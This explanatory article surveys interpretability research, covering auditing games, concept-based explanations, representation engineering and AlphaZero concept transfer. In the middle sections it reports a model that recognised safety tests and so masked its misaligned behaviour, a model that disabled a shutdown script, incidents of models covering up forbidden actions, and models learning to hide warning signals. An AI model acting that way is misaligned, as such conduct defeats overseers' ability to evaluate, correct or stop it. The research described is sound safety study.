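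Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of helper may matter less as agents become more capable. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when they tested it, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence. People might too, but AuditBench doesn't include any, so it is better evidence about how to build automated auditors than about whether explanations help human ones. The hidden behaviours are also narrow and artificial. Training a model to have them can leave unusually clear traces inside it, which could make them easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

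*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a later result that was more favourable to interpretability. Investigator agents with a tool that turns activations into readable descriptions beat the baselines on an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without the model's training data. But the audit covered only one model, and tools that worked on some of AuditBench's models were useless or harmful on others.

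### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Another way to test an explanation is to have someone use it to predict when a model will fail. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on this idea, which will be announced in July 2026. Entrants receive a difficult mathematics problem, a model that solved it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will still be right after the change.

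Mathematicians wrote a short program for each problem that calculates the correct answer for any permitted numbers, so the organisers can produce as many variants as they need. A model's solution counts as fragile if it gets most of the variants wrong, and as robust otherwise. The organisers planned to leave out borderline cases. With at least eight models, the 150 training problems and 30 private test problems give about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. An entry's score is the percentage of test cases it classifies correctly.

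Before the contest, the organisers tried two simple methods on one model with eight billion parameters. Random guessing would score 50%:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | 58.4% (± 7.5) |
| Signs of the model's confidence while it reasons | 69.2% (± 10.1) |

The probe was only slightly better than guessing, and the margins of error are too wide to be sure that confidence is the better signal. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 or 12 December.

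The challenge improves on most interpretability benchmarks by using leading mathematical models on difficult problems and by taking the right answers from the models' behaviour rather than from researchers' opinions about their mechanisms. It also corresponds to a real decision, since a company might have to choose between two models with the same test score. However, entrants can use token probabilities and other statistics that don't require looking inside the model, so a winning entry could predict failures accurately without explaining any of them. The organisers would need to compare entries that use activations with entries that don't before crediting interpretability for accurate predictions.

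### Should usefulness decide what researchers work on?

Auditing games and the AIMO challenge are examples of what Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team, calls proxy tasks. These are tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal researchers can't test yet, such as making sure that a future, much more capable system is safe. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy" differently, to mean an automatic score that stands in for people's judgement.

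In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had stopped aiming for a near-complete account of how networks work. They now choose a safety goal, find a measurable task that tracks it, and judge their methods by how well they do on that task. A task is suitable only if success would make them more confident of progress towards the goal.

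Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic took the difference between its activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) emphasised in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this method was very simple, and that years of ambitious reverse engineering had contributed nothing to the result.

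The example is a good one, but steering can create bad behaviour as well as reveal it. Steering towards honesty made AuditBench's models confess to faults they didn't have. Researchers have to rule out this effect before they treat the 8% as the model's real rate.

The team's second example is its own work on SAEs. In the first half of 2024 it worked mainly on making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, and Nanda doesn't think it learned much. It learned more once it tested SAEs on tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but did worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. The concept benchmarks gave similar results for known concepts.

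When researchers judge their work by whether it completes a task, they may not use interpretability at all. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they added an instruction that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied. They confirmed their explanation with this experiment, without examining the model's activations.

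Nanda and colleagues accept that people can optimise a proxy task until it no longer tracks the goal. For example, a lie detector that responded only to statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly chosen benchmark but miss a model that lied more carefully.

### The case for fuller understanding

One critic of the pragmatic approach objected that researchers can almost never predict how a major breakthrough will be used. Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its applications. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and say their own team disagrees about how many. But they think interpretability already has too much curiosity-driven work, because researchers enjoy it. They recommend exploring for a limited period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task that can test whether the discovery is real.

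In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for aiming at full understanding. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. This matters if future systems are very different from today's, because success on a task with a current model might not carry over to them.

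Gao agrees that researchers need measurable progress, but he would measure the explanations themselves. One test replaces a model's activations with values calculated from the written explanation of each feature, and checks whether the model still performs well. Another checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

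Gao sees encouraging progress on the weaker tests. The circuit published in 2022 for the indirect-object task had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, these circuits come from models that the team trained from scratch to have few connections. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models, but the comparison doesn't show that such small circuits can explain an ordinary model's behaviour.

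A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because a large model contains too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. Answering even one question perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter added that if the goal is only to give more reliable answers than simple methods do, its difference from the pragmatic approach is unclear. Another commenter defended the ambitious goal because simple methods may stop working once developers rely on them. A model trained against a warning signal may learn to hide the signal, whereas a fuller understanding could let developers correct the cause.

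The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues count correctly predicting something about a model as a proxy task, so a test of understanding can qualify. The two sides differ mainly on how soon the work should produce practical benefits. The pragmatic standard seems right for methods presented as tools for auditors or doctors, since those methods are supposed to be useful now. It is a poor test of research on small networks, where any practical benefits will come years later.

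Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it has turned to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing how models think at different levels of detail.

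One reason is that auditors may soon learn less from models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the model's reasoning was enough to explain why Gemini avoided shutdown, but this won't work on a model that leaves important steps out of what it writes.

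Another reason is that models have caused real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. These investigations are real tasks for interpretability, but unlike auditing games, they have no planted answer that investigators can check their explanations against.

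## What is the case for explaining models in human-level concepts?

Auditors, doctors and loan applicants can use an explanation only if they understand it. Many researchers therefore want to explain models in concepts such as "striped" or "bone spur" instead of activations and weights. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Explanations are for people.
2. People reason in concepts.
3. A full record of a network's calculation is true but useless to a person.
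4. Researchers should therefore explain models at a higher level, in concepts that people understand.

The argument also depends on the premise that human concepts can accurately describe what the network does, because an explanation in familiar concepts can be easy to understand and still be false.

Kim and colleagues expressed the problem mathematically when they introduced TCAV. They treat a model's internal state as a point in a space whose axes are things like pixels and activations. People think in a different space, whose axes are concepts. They define an interpretation as a function from the model's space to the human one, and they accept that this function may fail for some inputs and can't cover every human concept.

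### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can explain a machine that processes information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, applies them to neural networks. For the zebra classifier, the three levels might look like this:

| Level | What it explains | Zebra classifier |
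|---|---|---|
| Computational | The goal, and why the strategy suits it | Tell zebras from other animals by features that only zebras combine |
| Algorithmic | The representations and the steps | Detect stripes and a horse-like shape, then combine them |
| Implementation | How a physical device carries out the steps | Multiply large tables of numbers on a chip |

Researchers already know essentially everything about a network at the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a network's "straightforward explanation" as the full trace of its calculation for one input, such as the printout of every activation for the zebra photograph. The trace counts as a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input, but they don't consider it a good explanation.

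A trace also covers only one photograph, whereas "stripes raise the zebra score" covers thousands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression for this reason. A good explanation uses regularities to summarise many observations, so a person can predict new ones. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

Marr's levels are a good reason to explain models above the implementation level, but they don't favour human concepts over circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend mechanistic interpretability, also want explanations at the algorithmic and computational levels, and they want them detailed enough to turn into a working program. The explanation "detect stripes" doesn't meet that standard without an account of how the network detects stripes.

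### Can people understand what networks learn?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the missing premise the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligent system that has learned general knowledge, such as a network that does well on new data. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems up to some level of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

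The principle is presented as a conjecture, without supporting arguments. The alternative is that models depend on "alien concepts", which no explanation could make clear to a person. If a model used many of these for important decisions, interpretability research of any kind would have little chance of explaining it.

Explanatory optimism assumes that people have plenty of time, memory aids and good teaching, so it requires only that they could learn the model's concepts, not that they already have them. Explaining a model in familiar concepts requires the stronger assumption that the network has roughly the same concepts as people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as a separate claim. They cite evidence that people and current networks don't always share concepts, along with several theories that predict more agreement as networks grow.

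Researchers have responded to this uncertainty by using TCAV to test a trained network for one human concept at a time, and by building concept bottleneck models, which are trained to use human concepts from the start.

### How TCAV works

TCAV starts with a linear classifier that separates one layer's activations for images of striped things from those for random photographs. The unit vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. For each zebra photograph, a researcher calculates how fast the model's zebra score changes as the activations move in the direction v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the zebra score rises.

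The rate of increase is a directional derivative:

S = lim (ε → 0) of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

Here a stands for the photograph's activations, and h is the part of the network that turns them into a zebra score. The gradient ∇h(a) gives the rate at which the score changes with each activation.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). With invented gradients for five zebra photographs, the calculation would be:

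| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Derivative along v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0 |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | −2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = −0.4 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| 5 | (3, −1) | 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0 |

The derivative is positive for four of the five photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

This score could be an accident, because the classifier finds some direction v even when both sets of photographs are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. With five runs instead of 500 and invented scores, the results might be:

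| Concept | Scores in five runs | Average | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Dotted | 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

where t is the average's distance from 0.5, divided by the standard deviation over √5. At the usual 5% level, with the correction that Kim and colleagues apply for testing two hypotheses, t would have to exceed about 3.5. "Striped" passes and "dotted" doesn't. Something similar happened in their real experiment, where "dotted" got a high score for zebras in one layer and the test rejected it.

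The TCAV score is the share of photographs in which the concept raises the class score, regardless of how much. If stripes raised the zebra score by a tiny amount in every photograph, the TCAV score would be 1, the maximum. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could include the size of the effect.

They also checked TCAV against networks whose behaviour they could partly verify. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, where some of the captions were wrong. A network that relied on the captions should do badly without them, so they measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched these results.

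They then showed 50 people heat maps from two of the networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were. People answered correctly only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is good evidence that heat maps can mislead people about concepts, but weaker evidence for TCAV, because nobody in the experiment used TCAV scores.

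Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a model that graded an eye disease caused by diabetes. TCAV indicated that one kind of aneurysm influenced the model's "mild" grade, although doctors associate it with more severe disease. The model also often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw the results wanted to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight for the "mild" grade, but TCAV only measures a concept's influence and cannot change it.

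### How concept bottleneck models work

A concept bottleneck model lets a user make corrections of this general kind. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, described a simple way to build one from an ordinary network. They resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and train each neuron to predict its concept. The model then has two parts:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

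where g predicts the concepts ĉ from the image x, and f predicts the answer ŷ from those concepts alone. In the version that trains both parts together, training minimises

(error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts)

where a larger λ makes the concepts more accurate, possibly at the expense of the answer.

Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee X-ray as 0.2 + 0.8 × (narrowed joint) + 1.0 × (bone spur), where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if not. The model detects both, so its grade is 2.0. A radiologist notices that the "bone spur" is only a flaw in the image and changes that value to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.0 and shows exactly how much the supposed bone spur had contributed.

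Koh and colleagues tested their models on about 36,000 data points from a knee X-ray dataset, with 10 concepts that radiologists use, and on nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. They trained the two parts separately, one after the other, or jointly:

| Model | Error in arthritis grade (scale 0–3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
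| Concepts first, then answers | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Parts trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make X-ray grading less accurate, but even the best version misidentified more birds than the ordinary network did. The X-ray task suits the method well because doctors define the grade partly by these concepts.

To test corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced some predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting just two concepts reduced the error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No doctor made these corrections, so the result doesn't show whether doctors would make accurate ones. For birds, Koh and colleagues assumed that nobody misjudges a concept and that all birds of a species look alike, which they acknowledge is optimistic.

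Correcting the concepts can also increase the error, as it did slightly when Koh and colleagues gave them very little weight in joint training on the X-rays. The "bone spur" neuron in such a model may no longer stand for bone spurs, because training has adapted it to whatever improves the answer. A wider, related problem is leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself.

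Some evidence also supports building concepts into a model instead of looking for them afterwards. Linear probes on an ordinary network got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. In another test, Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background during training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the jointly trained bottleneck model 48.2%, probably because species on different backgrounds share concepts such as black wings. They designed this dataset to mislead a network that relies on backgrounds, and they don't expect every list of concepts to have the same benefit.

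The main practical drawback is that someone has to label every concept in every training image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites later versions that avoid this. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one method that converts a layer of a finished network into a bottleneck using only a small labelled set. Other versions model how concepts occur together, so correcting "black wings" could also update "black tail" and save the user a second correction.

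### Concepts in a large language model

The early bottleneck models had at most about a hundred concepts, far too few for a language model that writes about everything from cooking to computer code. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger bottleneck model, Steerling-8B, which their team built at Guide Labs. It has eight billion parameters and more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes such as sports to writing styles such as sarcasm.

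The team extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into the final list of concepts. People could not have labelled the training text with these concepts by hand, so the team trained a separate model to do it and used it on more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

Steerling-8B has a concept layer between the main network and its final step, which scores each possible token. The score for a token y is a sum:

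score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ is one concept's contribution, and ρ is the remainder that the concepts don't account for. In an invented example, the word "goal" might get 3 points from "football", 1.5 from "competition" and 0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 5. Removing "football" would lower the score to 2. TCAV can't make such a prediction, because its derivative describes only the effect of very small changes.

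Only the arithmetic is exact, not the concept's name. The sum also covers only the last step, so it shows that "football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the main network classified the text as being about football. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. A better test comes from smaller models that the team trained with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer lowered performance by a small, fixed amount across that range. The larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied more on concepts relative to the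 remainder.

These results weaken the common assumption that large language models can't be interpretable by design. Moshkovitz and colleagues accepted in 2026 that nobody knew how to build them that way. But Steerling-8B is still far smaller than the leading models, and the claim that the concept layer would take up less than 1% of a leading model's parameters is a projection. The method also doesn't help explain models that have already been trained without it.

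### The complex-systems argument

Another argument for high-level explanation is that low-level explanation won't work. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare AI models to the weather, living things and the mind. Each has a huge number of parts whose interactions produce patterns that aren't visible in any single part. Meteorologists don't predict storms by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should likewise start with the high-level properties of AI models.

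They add that people often can't explain their own decisions. A driver who chose one parking space over the next may have responded to many small influences without noticing them. If a model's decisions are similar, there may be no short chain of steps to find. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a more general version of this view, in which faithful explanations grow more complex as the system does, until they are useless to people.

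The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, making it over a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that if so short an explanation were accurate, developers could probably replace the model with something much simpler. In practice the explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

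This objection is strong against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but weaker against explaining one behaviour, because most of the weights may have little to do with that behaviour. It applies to human concepts at least as much as to circuits, since "the model is being honest" is far shorter than any circuit diagram and leaves out more unusual cases.

Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from the field's record that the returns on interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Researchers spent months finding the parts involved in a single task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. This is fair evidence of how much work circuit analysis took at that time. But their list of failures also includes heat maps, which the term "mechanistic interpretability"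 originally excluded.

### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) start from a concept such as honesty and look for a corresponding pattern of activity across many neurons. They call this approach top-down, in contrast to building an explanation up from neurons and circuits. They borrow the idea from a school of neuroscience that explains thought by patterns across populations of neurons rather than by connections between individual neurons.

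*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the method into two stages, reading and control. To read a concept, Zou and colleagues give the model many texts and ask it how much of the concept each contains. To read a behaviour such as honesty, they use pairs of prompts, one that calls for the behaviour and one that doesn't. They record the activations and fit a linear model to find the direction that best captures the differences. Controlling the model means changing its activations along that direction.

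Like TCAV, the method looks for one direction per human concept, but it doesn't need labelled examples and is meant to change the model's behaviour. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used it to raise accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the model's ordinary answers. This was the best result at the time. Later tests of similar methods were less favourable. In AxBench, prompting beat every steering method, and steering AuditBench's models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have. A direction that makes answers more accurate on one test may therefore not match what people mean by "honesty".

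Zou and colleagues also argue that circuits can't be the whole explanation, because some networks work surprisingly well after researchers remove entire layers. But this could also happen if a network has several circuits that do the same job.

### How mechanistic researchers reply

Mechanistic researchers can answer that the comparison with molecules misdescribes their work. In a paper that appeared before the essay, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers look for features, which are generally not single neurons. Zou and colleagues also overstate the contrast by associating mechanistic work with neurons and their connections, because many circuits consist of features or larger components.

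Networks are also much easier to study than the weather. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can measure every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any value. But they concede that researchers know every part of a network and still don't understand the whole, and that low-level findings might never add up to a higher-level explanation.

In *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum discussion of Hendrycks's criticism, one commenter replies more directly that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are only one option, and that researchers are also developing weight-based methods and networks that are easier to interpret from the start. This is a reasonable defence against the claim that the failure of SAEs dooms the field, but it doesn't answer the argument about complexity.

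The right level of detail depends on the explanation's purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a precise one. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases supports this view more than it supports their own conclusion, because someone who needs to know how a model behaves in rare, dangerous situations has more reason to examine the details, even if that is difficult.

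Later shifts in priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic fit the essay's scepticism about full reverse engineering. But both teams still study models' internals, and Gao's small circuits suggest that detailed explanations can be short, at least in networks trained for that purpose.

### How many concepts can people use?

Explanations meant for people have to be short enough to follow. Earlier concept-based methods used about 100 to 1,200 concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested smaller numbers with 125 people recruited online and concluded that explanations should use at most 32 concepts.

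Participants looked at photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms, and marked which concepts on a list were present. Each class had an explanation that gave points for certain concepts, so their marks determined which class scored highest. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether that class matched the model's prediction. Another group saw example photographs from each class instead of concepts, and chose the class themselves. There were always four classes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

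| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people found | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed a larger share of them, but the predictions hardly changed. These results don't suggest a sharp limit at 32, and nobody did the task with more than 32 concepts. The limit comes from a separate question, in which participants saw that explanations with more concepts were more accurate and chose the version they preferred. In total, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

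The study supports keeping explanations short, but 32 concepts is what participants with little knowledge of machine learning preferred, not a measured limit on what people can use. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers debugging a model might accept more concepts in return for accuracy. The task was also harder than reading most explanations, because participants had to find every concept themselves. A concept bottleneck model outputs the concepts it detected, so a user could check only the most important ones.

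The comparison with example photographs gives less support to the claim that people reason in concepts. Concepts improved predictions by less than five percentage points over the photographs, a small difference given how widely participants' results varied, and they took longer to use. The study therefore gives little evidence that concepts help people predict a model better than examples do, though people may still find concepts natural to talk about.

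An explanation can be short without restricting how many concepts the model uses. Steerling-8B could use all its 33,000 concepts and show a reader only the ten that contributed most to a word. If those ten made up 60% of the word's score, the display should include that percentage, because an unusual output could depend on the other 40%.

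## What are the objections to explaining models in human concepts?

Human concepts may not match what a model does. The model may rely on patterns that people have no words for, or a variable labelled with a concept such as "bone spur" may also carry other information. The explanation may depend on who chose the concepts and the example pictures. It also can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to include among the concepts.

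### Concepts without a human word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that machines' concepts differ from people's. One of their examples is move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. The program may have recognised a general pattern that people had not noticed. Hewitt and colleagues expect concepts to differ even when a human word seems to fit. For example, researchers found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but it probably did not track exactly what people mean by sentiment.

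Some researchers propose coining new words, some to teach human concepts to models and others to name machine concepts. Using new names for machine concepts would also help researchers avoid assuming that they match human ones.

To show how this could work, Hewitt and colleagues added a word to Google's Gemma language model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained only the new word's embedding, so Gemma behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

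Their "length" word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words." Each training example paired a response of the right length with one of the wrong length, and training adjusted the word's embedding to favour the right one. On new instructions, the model never met the length requirement without the new word, but many of its responses met it when the word was used.

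The length word gave people more control over Gemma, but they learned nothing about the model from it. Another experiment used a new word to learn about Gemma. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma answer each instruction several times and score its own answers, then trained a word for the answers it scored highest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. The word therefore revealed something about how Gemma rates answers, although ordinary English can describe it too. The effect was also modest, with average scores of 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" and 3.2 for "extremely not".

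Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts with a newer Gemma model. They measured how much of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training examples each word reproduced:

share of gap closed = (result with the word − usual result) / (result in training examples − usual result)

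They also asked Gemma what each new word meant. Another model summarised its answers to a questionnaire, and the researchers put this description into the prompt in place of the word. They tested Gemma's one-word synonyms in the same way. The results included:

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
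| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some of the synonyms Gemma listed made little sense to people. In an informal experiment, it gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training answers' average of 1.2. "Lack" also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Both models come from Google, so the effect may not extend to other companies' models.

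The "lack" example is good evidence that models can use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. But the researchers chose the seven concepts themselves, so these experiments don't show that new words can uncover a concept nobody knew about. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) doesn't show this either. It trains a word for an unwanted trait, uses that word as the whole system prompt during further training, and removes it before people use the model.

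One reply to the proposal for new words is that people already have enough, since they can always write a longer description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible but think it would make communication too cumbersome, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. Later results give the reply some support, since ordinary descriptions worked almost as well as the new words on average. Descriptions failed for the frequent use of "like", but that is easy to describe in English, so the problem was the model's description rather than the language.

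### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Another reply is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen once machines exceed human ability. Chess is a good place to look for evidence, because programs have long played better than people.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many human chess concepts in its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) then searched for concepts that people lacked.

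When AlphaZero evaluates a position, it compares many possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues took the sequence it rated best and several worse ones, and looked for a direction in its activations that separated the best sequence from the others at every step. This gave them many candidate concepts without human labels.

They then checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next they checked for novelty by trying to rebuild each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the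 remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
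| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Results rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would lose. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

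The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently didn't learn. It involved valuing space on the board above captured pieces. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in another afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group, and the grandmasters may have improved only because the lesson encouraged them to look for strange moves. A better test would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions and check whether they improve just as much.

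If the improvement was real, it supports the objection, because AlphaZero used ideas that world champions had missed. It also suggests that people can learn some of these ideas, since the champions did so from a few examples and without any new words. Schut and colleagues note that the elements of the bishop concept were already familiar and only their combination was new. They also find such concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, so an explanation in ordinary chess terms would have left something out.

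Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider a more extreme possibility, that language models use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Part of their argument is that a layer with N possible states has 2ᴺ possible properties, one for each way of dividing the states into two groups. Even 100 states would give about 10³⁰ properties, far more than people could describe one by one. But nearly all of these are arbitrary groupings that no model would use. Pierucci and colleagues accept that it is an empirical question whether models use any properties that humans cannot describe, and they outline how researchers could look for them.

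### Concepts that carry hidden information

Even when a model has a variable for a human concept, leakage can give its value more meaning than its name suggests. This mainly affects concept bottleneck models. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, illustrate it with a task that has two concepts. The right answer is "yes" if at least one of them is present. A model's value for concept 1 should depend only on concept 1, but training might produce the leaky values in this invented example:

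| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Right answer | Clean value for concept 1 | Leaky value for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No | 0 | 0.1 |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0 | 0.4 |
| Present | Absent | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |
| Present | Present | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |

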